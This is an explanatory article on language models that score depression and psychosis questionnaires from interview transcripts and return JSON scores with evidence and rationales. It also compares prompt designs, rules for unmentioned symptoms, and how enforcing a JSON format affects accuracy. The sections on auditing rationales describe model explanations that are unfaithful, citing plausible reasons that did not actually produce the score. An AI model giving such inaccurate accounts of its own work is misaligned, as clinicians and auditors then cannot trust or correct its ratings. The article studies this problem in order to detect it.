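# Scoring clinical questionnaires with language models that return JSON, and whether their written rationales can be audited

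## Clinical questionnaires, language-model raters and the meaning of an auditable rationale

Clinicians and researchers measure the severity of mental illness largely with questionnaires. A questionnaire divides a condition such as depression into separate symptoms, scores each one with a small whole number and adds up the scores. The patient fills it in, or a trained person does after an interview. Since about 2023, researchers have also tried using large language models, which are AI systems trained on text, as raters. The model reads an interview transcript or a clinician's note and returns the scores.

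Many of these systems return each score with a passage from the interview (the evidence excerpt) and a sentence or two of justification (the rationale). A rationale is auditable if someone other than the model can check it against the interview and the scoring rules. This is much of its appeal in a clinic, where a doctor who doubts a score will want to see the reasons for it. But a correct score can come with poor reasons, and even good reasons may have had nothing to do with how the model reached the score.

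### How a questionnaire turns symptoms into numbers

The most common scale in this research is the PHQ-8, the eight-item Patient Health Questionnaire for depression. Its items cover loss of interest, low mood, sleep, tiredness, appetite, feelings of failure, concentration, and slowed or restless movement. For each item, the respondent picks how often the symptom bothered them over the last two weeks: "not at all" (0), "several days" (1), "more than half the days" (2) or "nearly every day" (3). Wording that defines a score in this way is called an anchor, and the full set of anchors and scoring rules is called the rubric.

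*PHQ-8 Days* (Dhingra, Kroenke and colleagues, 2011) converts day counts from a US telephone survey into item scores: 0 or 1 day scores 0, 2 to 6 days score 1, 7 to 11 score 2, and 12 to 14 score 3. The ordinary form uses phrases such as "several days" and doesn't define them in numbers, but people who build automated raters often borrow these ranges. The PHQ-8 measures how often a symptom occurs rather than how severe it is, so thirteen nights of slightly poor sleep in a fortnight score 3, while two sleepless nights score only 1.

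The eight scores add up to a total between 0 and 24. Totals of 0 to 4 count as no significant symptoms, 5 to 9 as mild, 10 to 14 as moderate, 15 to 19 as moderately severe and 20 to 24 as severe. This label combines all eight items, so a one-point change on a single item can change it. A total of 10 or more is a positive screen. *Equivalency of the diagnostic accuracy of the PHQ-8 and PHQ-9* (Wu, Levis and colleagues, 2019) pooled data on 16,742 people from 54 studies and found that 10 was the best cut-off for the PHQ-8 when judged against semi-structured diagnostic interviews. The best cut-off is also 10 for the PHQ-9, which has a ninth question about thoughts of death and self-harm.

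A positive screen does not establish a diagnosis. In *The PHQ-8 as a measure of current depression in the general population* (2009), only 49.7% of the 17,040 survey respondents who scored 10 or more on the questionnaire met its own stricter criteria for major depressive disorder. Even a model that reproduced every PHQ-8 total perfectly would therefore be reproducing only screening results.

### Self-report and clinician-rated scales

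| Scale | Subject | Who rates | Items | Item scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-8 | Depression | Patient | 8 | 0–3 |
| PCL-5 (PTSD Checklist) | Post-traumatic stress disorder | Patient | 20 | 0–4 |
| MADRS (Montgomery–Åsberg scale) | Depression | Clinician | 10 | 0–6 |
| HAMD or HAM-D (Hamilton scale) | Depression | Clinician | 17, more in longer versions | mostly 0–2 or 0–4 |
| BPRS (Brief Psychiatric Rating Scale) | Psychosis and general symptoms | Clinician | 24 | 1–7 |
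| PSYCHS | Early signs of psychosis | Clinician | 15 | 0–6 |

Patients rate themselves on self-report scales, while on clinician-rated scales a trained interviewer listens to and watches the patient, then applies the anchors, which are written descriptions of the scores. *LLAMADRS* (Kebe, Girard and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on MADRS interviews conducted by trained raters. As part of that training, each rater had to reach a set level of agreement on separate calibration interviews before rating alone. Only the even scores on each MADRS item have written descriptions, and a 3 means something between mild and moderate. Totals run from 0 to 60, with moderate depression starting at 20 and severe at 35.

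Clinician-rated and self-report scales do not measure quite the same thing. Rubene-Kesele, Dechantsreiter and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement and Divergence Between Clinician-Rated and Self-Report Measures of Depression Symptom Severity*, gave both kinds to 108 patients with major depression. Correlations between clinician-rated and self-report scales ranged from 0.38 to 0.55, and patients with identical clinician ratings reported widely different severity. *A factor analytic comparison of three commonly used depression scales* found that, except for items on sleep, appetite and weight, patient-rated items clustered with one another rather than with clinician-rated items on the same symptoms. A model's agreement with a reference score therefore means little unless we know whether the clinician or the patient gave that score.

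### From questionnaire to conversation

The text a model rates is sometimes a clinician's note, as in *Measuring Depression Severity With Clinical Global Impression–Severity Scale Scores From Clinical Notes* (Li, Zirikly and colleagues, 2026), where models rated overall severity. A quotation from a note shows what the clinician chose to write down, which may not be what the patient said. More often the text is an interview transcript, very often from one family of recordings.

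The Distress Analysis Interview Corpus is a family of interview datasets from the University of Southern California. Its best-known part, DAIC-WOZ, holds 189 interviews of 7 to 33 minutes, according to USC ICT's *DAIC-WOZ Database*. The interviewer, Ellie, is an animated character controlled by a person in another room, and "WOZ" stands for Wizard of Oz. An extended version, E-DAIC, adds 86 interviews in which software alone controls Ellie, for 275 in total. The participants were not selected by diagnosis. *SIGMA* (2026), one of many projects to use the corpus, describes them as US adults, drawn from veterans and the general population, who answered advertisements and flyers.

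Three features of these recordings matter for anyone auditing a score.

- Participants filled in the PHQ-8 before they met Ellie, along with the PCL-C, an older 17-item relative of the PCL-5. The reference number therefore existed before the conversation did, and no clinician's judgement went into it.
- Item-by-item answers are scarcer than totals. Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, had PHQ-8 totals for all 189 DAIC-WOZ participants but item scores for only 142.
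- DAIC-WOZ transcripts include both speakers, whereas E-DAIC supplies only the participant's side. To recover Ellie's questions, the team behind *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (2026) had to transcribe the audio again. An answer such as "yeah, pretty much every day" is worthless as evidence without the question.

Ellie asks open questions instead of administering the PHQ-8, and people answer with words like "lately" and "sometimes" rather than a count of days. AI Psychiatrist's *Task Validity* (2026), a page from an open-source project that scores PHQ-8 items from these transcripts, describes the task as often "underdetermined" because the information needed to choose between a 1 and a 2 may be absent, in which case a better model would not find it either. Someone filling in the paper form can think back over two weeks, while the model has only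 a quarter of an hour of talk, in which appetite may never come up.

A rater in that position can guess a frequency, abstain by returning "cannot be scored" for the item, or treat silence as absence and enter a 0. Lin compared 880 model raters, each combining one of 11 models with a particular wording, answer format and scoring rule. Instructing raters to score unmentioned symptoms as absent lowered the median share of participants who screened positive by 27 percentage points, even though the participants were the same.

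Some items cannot be rated from text alone. In *Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model* (Lee, Han and Woo, 2026), a model rated how strongly each DAIC-WOZ participant expressed the eight PHQ-8 symptoms. Seven of the eight ratings correlated with the participants' own answers. The exception was slowed or restless movement, which an interviewer can see but a transcript seldom records. Clinician-rated scales contain more items of this kind, such as those on manner and appearance.

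### How studies measure agreement

Most evaluations compare the model's scores with a reference and report one or more of the following.

- Mean absolute error (MAE): the average distance between the model's score and the reference, in points on the scale.
- Intraclass correlation (ICC): the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between patients, as opposed to differences between raters and noise.
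- Weighted kappa: agreement between two raters beyond what chance would produce, with a heavier penalty for larger misses.
- Krippendorff's alpha: another chance-corrected measure of agreement, usable with any number of raters and with missing ratings.
- AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve): the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it; 0.5 is no better than chance.
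- Sensitivity: the share of people with the condition whom the test flags.
- Specificity: the share of people without the condition whom the test correctly leaves unflagged.

An MAE of 0.6 is a tenth of the range of a MADRS item but a fifth of the range of a PHQ-8 item. ICCs are harder to compare because there are several versions. In *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk*, Chen, Horga and Escola (2025) had a model score the BPRS from interviews with people at high risk of schizophrenia. They report an ICC of 0.73 when the transcript came from a PSYCHS interview, and compare it with an ICC of 0.70 between human raters in a 1993 study. Their version describes the average of the ratings and ignores any constant gap between the raters. With two raters, 0.73 on that version is equivalent to about 0.57 for a single rating. The 1993 study did not state which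 version it used, so the comparison with human raters is less reliable than it first appears.

In the same study, the ICC fell to 0.42 when the transcript came from a free-form conversation, but the share of the model's item scores within one point of the clinician's rose slightly, from a median of 84% across items to 88%. The model's average total in those conversations was 28, while the true average was about 38 and the lowest possible total is 24. Most patients probably score near the minimum on most items, so a rater that leans towards "absent" is rarely off by more than a point but still tells patients apart poorly.

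AUC is also limited because it measures only how well a rater orders people. Lin found that two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, had typical AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80. Out of 100 people, of whom 30 would screen positive on the questionnaire, Qwen would flag 24 and Mistral would flag 80. Mistral over-rates, meaning it tends to give scores higher than the reference.

### The record and its four tests

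None of these statistics touches the rationale. To check that, one needs the model's answer in a form that keeps each score next to its grounds, and researchers mostly use JSON, a plain-text format of named fields and values that software can read. A record with two fields looks like this:

```json
{"item": "sleep", "score": 2}
```

A schema is a machine-readable description of what such a record must contain. In this case, "item" must be one of eight permitted names and "score" must be a whole number from 0 to 3. A record with a score of 5, or with the word "often" in place of a number, breaks the schema, but a record that wrongly gives the sleep item a 2 for someone who slept soundly all fortnight still satisfies it. Fuller records also contain the evidence excerpt and the rationale, and four tests apply to them. The invented cases below all concern the sleep item of the PHQ-8.

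Quote authenticity means that the excerpt occurs in the source and was said by the speaker to whom the record attributes it. Suppose Ellie asks, "Do you have trouble sleeping most nights?" and the participant answers, "Not really." The model returns valid JSON with the excerpt "trouble sleeping most nights", attributed to the participant. A text search would find those words in the transcript, so the error shows up only when the speaker label is checked too.

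Evidence sufficiency is whether the source contains enough information about the right person, symptom and period to score the item. Suppose a veteran says, "I hardly slept at all when I was deployed," and the record quotes the sentence exactly. If the deployment ended six years ago and nothing else in the interview concerns sleep, the model should abstain from scoring an item about recent sleep.

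Score support means that the evidence and the rubric together lead to the assigned number rather than a neighbouring one. Another participant says, "I wake up at three about two nights a week, it's been like that for months." That is about four nights in a fortnight, which the PHQ-8 scores as 1, "several days". The model returns a 2, with the rationale that the participant describes regular, long-standing sleep disruption. The rationale is true, but it doesn't justify a 2, because the PHQ-8 gives no extra points for how long a problem has lasted.

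In practice the gap can be harder to spot. AI Psychiatrist's *PHQ-8*, a page of the same project's documentation, includes a sample record for the loss-of-interest item. The excerpt is a remark about having once loved hiking and now lacking the motivation. The record gives a score of 2 and cites "frequency cues" as the reason, but the remark contains none and would support a 1 or a 3 equally well.

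Whether a rationale supports its score also depends on rules that a reader may not know. *Development of the PSYCHS* (Woods, Parker and colleagues, 2023) sets out the rules for scoring unusual beliefs. The rater first judges the content of the belief and how firmly the person holds it, and considers distress and disruption to daily life only when those two judgements point to different scores. A rationale that justifies a 5 by the patient's distress may read well even though the rater applied the wrong rule.

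Faithfulness is whether the rationale reflects what produced the score. Suppose a participant says, "I'm up until four nearly every night, the last month or so." The record quotes this, cites the anchor "nearly every day" and gives a 3, so it passes the other three tests. An auditor then changes only that sentence in the transcript to "I sleep fine" and runs the model again, but the score is still 3. Something else in the input, perhaps the gloomy tone of the rest of the interview, was enough to produce that score, and the auditor could not have found this out by rereading the original record.

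The worry has some basis in these interviews. When Lin gave the models only Ellie's side of the conversation, their median AUC was 0.59, a little better than chance. Follow-up questions contain hints about the person answering them, and a model could use those hints while quoting the participant. Lee and colleagues, who regard models' explanations of their own decisions as often unfaithful, had the model rate only 23 features of each interview, from low mood to all-or-nothing thinking. An ordinary linear regression, whose weights anyone can read, then turned those ratings into a PHQ-8 total.

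## What the prompt asks for and which fields the model must return

An auditor can check only what the record contains, and researchers decide what it contains when they write the prompt. A scoring prompt usually gives the model a role, the rubric, the period to consider, a rule for symptoms the patient never mentions, and the schema for the answer, sometimes with worked examples. Published prompts differ on nearly all of these, and some of the differences change what a score means.

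### The parts of a scoring prompt

Many prompts begin by assigning the model a role. In *Large Language Models for Distress Rating in Korean Psycho-Oncology Interviews*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) cast the model as a psychiatrist who specialises in cancer patients. The role may matter little. Lin tested five wordings of the same request, and the one in a psychiatrist's voice changed about 7% of screening decisions, the least of any rewording, while switching models changed 35%.

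Kebe and colleagues don't assign the model a role. They ask it to predict the rating that "the practitioner would likely give", which is slightly different from applying the rubric. A model could do this well by picking up how practitioners tend to score, and its rationale would then be a justification for a prediction of someone else's judgement.

The same prompt then gives the rubric, which for the MADRS item on reported sadness defines the symptom and lists the anchors, from occasional sadness that fits the circumstances (0) to unvarying misery (6). A 2 is "Sad or low but brightens up without difficulty", and a 4 is a pervasive gloom that events can still lift. Odd scores have no description, so a rationale for a 3 has to show that the patient's sadness is more severe than a 2 but less severe than a 4.

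Researchers who use the PHQ-8 often leave its definitions out of the prompt because models already know the scale. This doesn't work for less common scales, as Chen, Horga and Escola report in the journal version of their BPRS study, *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity Scores* (2026). They had 651 BPRS assessments of 409 people, and their main analysis used 374 PSYCHS interviews and 238 free-form ones, all in English. OpenAI's o3-mini read each transcript and returned JSON listing the 24 symptoms, each with an explanation and a rating from 1 to 7.

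o3-mini could not reliably list the 24 BPRS symptoms without the manual, so the researchers put the full manual into the prompt. The manual's instructions omit that a rating of 1 means the symptom is absent. Without this definition, a model has no sure way to record absence, so the researchers added it to every symptom. They also placed the request for scores and explanations both above and below the manual. They warn that wording changes that looked harmless shifted the scores strongly in early tests.

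With the completed prompt, the average predicted total from PSYCHS interviews was 36, close to the true average of 38. Predicted and true totals correlated at 0.58 for PSYCHS interviews and 0.39 for free-form ones. The model rated anxiety and depression too low in both kinds of interview. In the PSYCHS interviews it also rated disorganised thinking too high, and it did better on symptoms that patients describe than on those an interviewer observes. With the same English prompt, ICCs for foreign-language transcripts, mostly Spanish and Korean, were 0.70 for PSYCHS interviews and 0.63 for free-form ones. For 9 of the 57 Spanish transcripts, the model wrote its explanations in Spanish, which the schema did not prevent. Chen and colleagues call the explanations "sensible", but the agreement figures cover only the numerical ratings.

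A prompt may need to define the items of even a familiar scale. AI Psychiatrist's *Hypotheses for Improvement* (2026) describes a passage in which a participant who drives a bus talks about needing rest and feeling tired. A model gave the passage a 3 for sleep. The PHQ-8 sleep item covers trouble sleeping or sleeping too much, and tiredness has a separate item.

The prompt also has to state the period to be scored, because people in interviews talk about their whole lives. Kebe and colleagues specify the last week and exclude the patient's history and general condition. If the prompt states the period, an auditor can reject a score based on something from last year.

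### What descriptions, examples and reasoning contribute

Kebe and colleagues tested how much the rubric and worked examples help 25 open models with 0.6 billion to 400 billion parameters. Their data came from 541 interviews with 277 psychiatric inpatients, and each interview was scored by one rater. For each MADRS item, the full prompt contained the definition, the anchors and seven worked examples, one for each score from 0 to 6. Each example contained an interview excerpt, a rating, an explanation and the lines that supported the rating.

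The researchers then removed these components in turn. They used the standard version of Qwen 3 Next and the reasoning version, which writes out its working before it answers. The figures are mean absolute errors per item, on the 0–6 scale.

| What the prompt contained | Standard version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions and examples | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Descriptions only | 0.94 | 0.90 |
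| Examples only | about 0.98 | about 0.98 |
| Neither | 1.15 | 0.97 |

The descriptions helped more than the examples. The reasoning version gained almost nothing from examples, and it had a clear advantage only when the prompt contained neither descriptions nor examples. These results come from one model on one scale, but they suggest that a team with limited time should spend it on the descriptions.

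The nine standard models had a lower average error (0.87) than the sixteen reasoning models (0.99). I would not read much into that gap, because the reasoning group includes all the smallest models.

The best standard and reasoning models performed almost equally well, with 0.74 for Qwen 2.5 72B and 0.76 for the largest reasoning version of Qwen 3.

Some reasoning models also used up their output allowance before giving an answer. The nine standard models never returned an invalid rating, but one 30-billion-parameter reasoning model failed about 176 times per run across the ten items. Kebe and colleagues counted each failure as an error of 6 points, so failures account for roughly a fifth of that model's average error of 1.02. Later work, including *The MADRS Pipeline* (2026), has used the prompt as a point of comparison.

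Worked examples can also vary from patient to patient. Greene, Blair and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychiatrist Assistant*, searched other interviews for passages similar to the new patient's and showed the model those passages with their known scores. The average PHQ-8 item error fell from 0.796 to 0.619. In *AI Psychiatrist*, an attempt to reproduce that system, the error for 41 participants instead rose from 0.608 without examples to 0.657 with them. In an earlier run of the reproduction, the search supplied examples for only 15% of item ratings, so the method could rarely have helped.

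Retrieved examples can also do harm. When Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues (2026) added sample cases from a clinical manual in *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk*, accuracy did not improve. Models sometimes attributed a sample case's symptoms to the patient, and a rationale based on that mistake describes the sample case instead of the patient.

For 153 patients with at least two assessments, Chen and colleagues gave the model the patient's previous interview and its clinician-assigned scores as an example, along with the current interview. The root-mean-square error of the total, which weights large misses more heavily, was 6.3 points, compared with 7.2 for reusing the previous total. Adding the old interview without its scores did worse than reusing the total, so much of the accuracy seems to come from the old scores. A rationale that discusses only the current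 interview could therefore omit much of what determined the score.

### The fields, one by one

Here is an invented PHQ-8 record for a participant who talked about most of the symptoms but never mentioned slowed or restless movement. The prompt instructs the model to score unmentioned symptoms as 0.

```json
{
  "items": [
    {"item": "interest",
     "evidence": "Some days I can't be bothered with my guitar",
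     "rationale": "Loses interest in a hobby on some days.",
     "score": 1},
    {"item": "mood",
     "evidence": "I've been down more days than not",
     "rationale": "Low mood on more than half the days.",
     "score": 2},
    {"item": "sleep",
     "evidence": "I'm up until three most nights",
     "rationale": "Trouble sleeping on more than half the days.",
     "score": 2},
    {"item": "energy",
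     "evidence": "Most days I'm worn out by lunchtime",
     "rationale": "Tired on more than half the days.",
     "score": 2},
    {"item": "appetite",
     "evidence": "I skipped dinner a few times, just wasn't hungry",
     "rationale": "Poor appetite on several days.",
     "score": 1},
    {"item": "self-worth",
     "evidence": "Now and then I feel I've let my family down",
     "rationale": "Feels like a failure on several days.",
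     "score": 1},
    {"item": "concentration",
     "evidence": "No, I can still read for hours",
     "rationale": "Denies trouble concentrating.",
     "score": 0},
    {"item": "movement",
     "evidence": null,
     "rationale": "Not mentioned, so scored as absent.",
     "score": 0}
  ],
  "total": 9,
  "category": "mild"
}
```

The evidence field here holds a quotation, which software can search for in the transcript. Kebe and colleagues ask for line numbers, in a field called `key_utterances`, and add `most_relevant_question` for the interviewer's question. With line numbers the model cannot misquote, and the cited line also shows who was speaking, but the reader has to open the transcript to read it. *EDA* (2026), a system for analysing depression interviews, requires both the quotation and the identifier of the segment it came from. It also records whose symptom it was and when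 it occurred, and lists explicit denials separately from symptoms. In the record above, that would distinguish the 0 for concentration, where the participant denied a problem, from the 0 for movement, which never came up.

The way a model writes the item score affects the results, even though the score looks like the simplest field. When Lin asked for letters from A to D instead of digits, the median AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.71. Reversing the letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" rather than "not at all", changed the share of participants who screened positive by a median of 21 percentage points, although the patients and their symptoms were the same.

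The rationale field goes by several names, including `explanation`, `reason` and `summary`. Kebe and colleagues ask for "a brief explanation" of two or three sentences, which a model can supply without mentioning an anchor or ruling out the neighbouring scores. An auditor needs the anchor and the case against neighbouring scores to check whether the rationale supports the score, so it makes sense for the prompt to ask for them. Designs also differ on whether the rationale comes before or after the score, which can matter because a model writes its answer in order and the first field can influence the second.

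Some systems also have the model return its confidence. Gong and Guecha (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at eRisk 2026*, built an interviewing system for a competition in which language models play the patients. After every turn, a scoring model estimates all 21 items of the Beck Depression Inventory, each from 0 to 3, and gives a confidence for each estimate. The system uses these confidences to choose its next questions and can stop once they all exceed 0.6. The researchers picked that threshold by hand, without true scores to test it against. A prompt can also fix the confidence in advance, as in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* (2025), where the model must answer "No" with confidence 9 for any symptom the transcript doesn't mention.

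The schema needs a value that the model can return when it abstains. AI Psychiatrist accepts "N/A" in its `score` field. Kebe and colleagues' schema permits only 0 to 6, and they give a missing rating the maximum error, so a model that abstained would look worse than one that guessed.

*HiMA-MDD* (2026), another depression-scoring system, returns a score along with a verdict on whether the evidence is sufficient. In its sample record for low mood, the verdict is "sufficient" and the score is 3, which matches the participant's own answer. The passages shown mention hitting "rock bottom" and having a diagnosis, but not how many days the low mood was present, so someone has to check the verdict too.

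Software can calculate the total from the item ratings, which seems to be more accurate than asking the model for it. In Kebe and colleagues' tests of Qwen 2.5 72B, the average error on the 60-point MADRS total was 5.5 points when the model gave the total directly and 3.8 when software summed its item ratings. Summing may not explain the whole difference, because the model read the full interview for a direct total but only the relevant part for each item. Kebe and colleagues also attribute part of the gap among reasoning models to invalid totals, but the failure counts they cite match the sums of the ten item counts, so they appear to describe failed item ratings instead.

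The category can come from a lookup table once the total is known.

### One call or several

Researchers also have to decide how much to ask for at once.

| Design | Scale | Calls to the model | Main fields for each item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | BPRS | One for all 24 items | Explanation, rating |
| Kim and colleagues | 39 distress items | One for all items | Score, short justification |
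| Kebe and colleagues | MADRS | One per item | `rating`, `explanation`, `key_utterances`, `most_relevant_question` |
| Zhu and colleagues | PSYCHS | One per symptom domain | `severity`, `frequency`, `summary` |
| AI Psychiatrist | PHQ-8 | One to extract quotations, one to score | `evidence`, `reason`, `score` |

Scoring one item per call leaves room in the prompt for detailed guidance. With seven worked examples per item, a prompt that scored all ten MADRS items at once would contain 70 interview excerpts. The drawback of scoring items separately is that evidence for one item can appear in an answer about another. Zhu and colleagues divide each interview into sections by symptom, and they point out that a patient may mention hearing voices while answering a question about unusual thoughts. A prompt containing only the section on voices would omit that answer. Kim and colleagues avoid this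 by supplying the complete interview as well as the passage for each item.

AI Psychiatrist's *Clinical Understanding* describes separate calls for extraction and scoring. The extraction call reads the transcript and returns a possibly empty list of quotations for each PHQ-8 item. Software discards any quotations it cannot find in the transcript. The scoring call then receives the transcript, the remaining quotations and any retrieved examples, and returns the scores with reasons.

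This way the model extracts the quotations before it gives the final score, so it can't select them afterwards to fit that score. But the scoring call still includes the whole transcript, so the score may rest on something that isn't in any of the quotations. Withholding the transcript from the scoring call would prevent this, though the score could then never reflect a remark that the extraction call had missed.

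The instructions also have to keep extraction separate from scoring. AI Psychiatrist's extraction prompt tells the model to determine the PHQ-8 score too, even though the schema for that call has no field for it. The project team suspects that this encourages the model to tidy up or merge quotations instead of copying them. In one run, an exact-text search failed to find about half of the extracted quotations, though the team has not established that the mixed instructions were the cause. *EDA*'s extraction prompt, by contrast, forbids the model to "estimate questionnaire scores".

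### Three rules for a symptom nobody mentioned

The movement item in the invented record was scored 0 because the participant never mentioned movement. This follows one of three rules in use, and a zero means something different under each.

Under the rule "score 0", a zero can mean that the patient denied the symptom or that the subject never came up. *DS@GT at eRisk 2025* (2025), an earlier entry in the same competition, uses the instruction "Default to 0 if no information". Its prompt also allows scores above 0 on three sensitive items, including one on suicidal thoughts, only if the person raises the subject or strongly implies it. A 0 on that item therefore doesn't show that anyone asked about suicidal thoughts. Lin's similar instruction to rate unmentioned symptoms as absent sharply reduced the number of positive screens.

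Gong and Guecha noticed that default zeros were lowering their totals, so they added a partial correction. Each symptom has three related symptoms assigned to it. If all three score above 2 with confidence above 0.7, the system gives the unexplored symptom their average, capped at 2. With whole-number scores, all three must be 3, and the result is always 2. No excerpt from the patient can support this score, because the conversation never reached the symptom.

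The "score low" rule applies to weak evidence as well as to symptoms the patient never mentions. Kim and colleagues instruct the model to choose a lower score when the frequency, duration or effect of a symptom is unclear. A zero can therefore also mean that the patient mentioned the symptom too vaguely to count, and a 1 may mean either a mild symptom or a probable 2 that the model marked down. In the invented record, the sleep quotation doesn't mention the last two weeks, so a cautious model might enter a 1 and bring the total to 8.

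Under the rule "abstain", a zero should mean that the interview contains evidence that the symptom is absent. AI Psychiatrist tells the model to enter "N/A" "rather than assuming absence". The movement score in the invented record would then be empty, and the true total could be anywhere from 9 to 12. That range includes both "mild" and "moderate", so AI Psychiatrist's software would leave the category blank. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) points out that clinical scores can sometimes support a decision even when items are missing. If the other seven items had added up to 10 or more, the participant would screen positive whatever the missing score was, and if they had added up to 6 or less, no missing score could bring the total to the threshold.

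AI Psychiatrist's prompt allows a numeric score only when the evidence "clearly indicates frequency", so the system leaves about half of all items unscored. Some of those items have no quotations, while others have relevant quotations that don't show how often the symptom occurred.

To fill in more items, the project has proposed letting the model infer frequency from ordinary language and record the inference in the `reason` field. "Lately" would count as several days, "always" as nearly every day, and "most days" as more than half the days, which is how "most nights" became a 2 in the invented record. The proposal also treats being unable to work as a sign that a symptom occurs on more than half the days, which confuses severity with frequency.

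## How valid JSON is enforced and what this does to the answers

A model may return output that software cannot read, even when the prompt describes the schema carefully. It may put a sentence before the record, write "2-3" in the score field or run out of tokens partway through an item. Researchers have several ways to prevent or fix these errors, but some of them can change the score.

### Four ways to get a valid record

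The simplest way to get valid JSON is to ask for it in the prompt. How well this works depends on the model. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five small open models on 14 tasks. The share of answers that matched the schema ranged from 78.6% to 100% across the models.

Companies that sell access to models also offer a structured-output mode, in which the developer submits the schema separately from the prompt. According to *ExtractBench* (2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all turn the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which tokens may come next, and so guarantee that the record fits the schema. Each company supports only part of the JSON Schema language and may reject a complicated schema.

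Researchers who run an open model on their own machines can do the same with free software such as Outlines or XGrammar. Both options use constrained decoding.

The last way is to let the model answer freely, then have software repair invalid output or prompt the model again until it returns a valid record.

### Constrained decoding, one token at a time

Before writing each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Constrained decoding sets the probability to zero for any token that would break the schema, then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

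Suppose a record has reached `"score":` and the schema permits only 0, 1, 2 or 3. The probabilities here are invented.

| Next token | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| `0` | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| `1` | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| `2` | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| `3` | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Quotation mark (start of a phrase such as "several days") | 0.15 | 0 |
| `null` (no score) | 0.05 | 0 |

The four digits had a combined probability of 0.80, so the software divides each digit's probability by 0.80. A 2 is still one and a half times as likely as a 1. After the digit, the schema permits only a comma or a closing brace, so the model cannot answer 2.5.

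The mask has a larger effect when the patient never mentioned the symptom. Suppose the model gives `null` a probability of 0.70 and the digits 0 to 3 probabilities of 0.15, 0.09, 0.05 and 0.01. If the schema doesn't allow `null`, the software divides each digit's probability by their sum, 0.30, which raises the probability of a 0 from 0.15 to 0.50. The finished record contains a 0, with no sign that the model would probably have returned `null`.

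*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) points out that the mask also checks only one token at a time. If a model mistakenly starts to write the number of days, 13, instead of the score, one digit at a time, the schema permits the 1 and blocks the 3. The record then gives a score of 1, although thirteen days should score 3. Without the mask, someone would at least have noticed the invalid 13.

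*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that masking cannot make the correct answer less likely if the model's reasoning is already fixed and the schema permits that answer. At each step, the software divides the correct token's probability by the combined probability of all permitted tokens. Since that total is never more than 1, the correct token's probability either rises or stays the same. The second condition fails when the schema accepts only numbers and an item's correct answer is "cannot be scored".

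### What enforcement costs

Enforcing valid JSON slows models modestly. Chavan found that XGrammar slowed most models by less than 4%, and Outlines slowed most by 9% to 13%. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured a slowdown of between 5% and 21%.

The argument about accuracy began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024). According to *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026), models in that study reasoned worse when they had to answer in JSON, XML or YAML, and stricter requirements made their reasoning worse still. The software company dottxt objected that the comparison was unfair.

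*The Format Tax* measures the effect of requesting a format separately from the effect of masking. Six open models answered mathematics problems, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, either as free text or in one of four formats. On average, requesting a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points, and masking lowered it by a further 1.6. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick conclude that the prompt causes most of the loss.

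That conclusion is weaker when models answer mathematics problems in JSON. The table gives their results on 500 competition problems, with changes from free-text accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 84.4% | −6.8 | −12.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.0% | −9.1 | −15.6 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 91.4% | −4.7 | −3.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 90.5% | −6.3 | −9.8 |
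| SmolLM3 3B | 67.4% | −11.9 | −22.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 71.7% | −1.0 | −0.9 |

For four of the six models, enforcement cost another 3.5 to 10.9 points.

Verma reaches the opposite conclusion, that the masking causes the loss of accuracy. He tested three models on 200 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Asking for JSON improved accuracy for two models and lowered it by 3.4 points for the third. Enforcing JSON then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3 8B, 4.4 points for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, which fell from 80.5% to 55.2%.

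The two studies disagree partly because *The Format Tax* averages over four formats and three kinds of task, while Verma tested only JSON on mathematics. Most of the remaining difference comes from Llama, though Verma's set-up may matter as much as the model. In *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (Le, 2026), the same Llama model scored 79.5% on GSM8K with enforced JSON with reasoning and answer fields, so enforcement alone cannot explain a fall to 55.2%.

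Fan asked for JSON in the prompt, using a 1,774-character schema with many fields, and did not test token-level masking. On hard competition mathematics, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% and GPT-4o mini from 62.3% to 34.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at about 89%. A prompt that asked for the same analysis in prose lowered Haiku's score by only 8 points, so the length of the instructions was not the main problem. Fan argues that formatting and reasoning compete for a model's capacity, so accuracy falls only when a model is near its limit. The evidence that Sonnet is unaffected is weak, though, because it scored 60% and 63% in two later repeats with the long schema. Fan attributes these lower scores to changes in the provider's service.

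Haiku's accuracy did not fall in *The Format Tax*. Fan's limit of 2,048 tokens explains much of the difference, since it cut off 49% of Haiku's JSON answers. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, Haiku reached 84.0% accuracy. *The Format Tax* also used a shorter schema, with only a reasoning field and an answer, and Haiku's accuracy did not fall when Fan tried a similarly short one. A PHQ-8 item with one rationale is closer to the short schema, but a single record with explanations for all 24 BPRS symptoms could exceed the same token limit.

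GPT-4o mini's loss has a different cause, because none of its answers were cut off and a higher limit barely helped.

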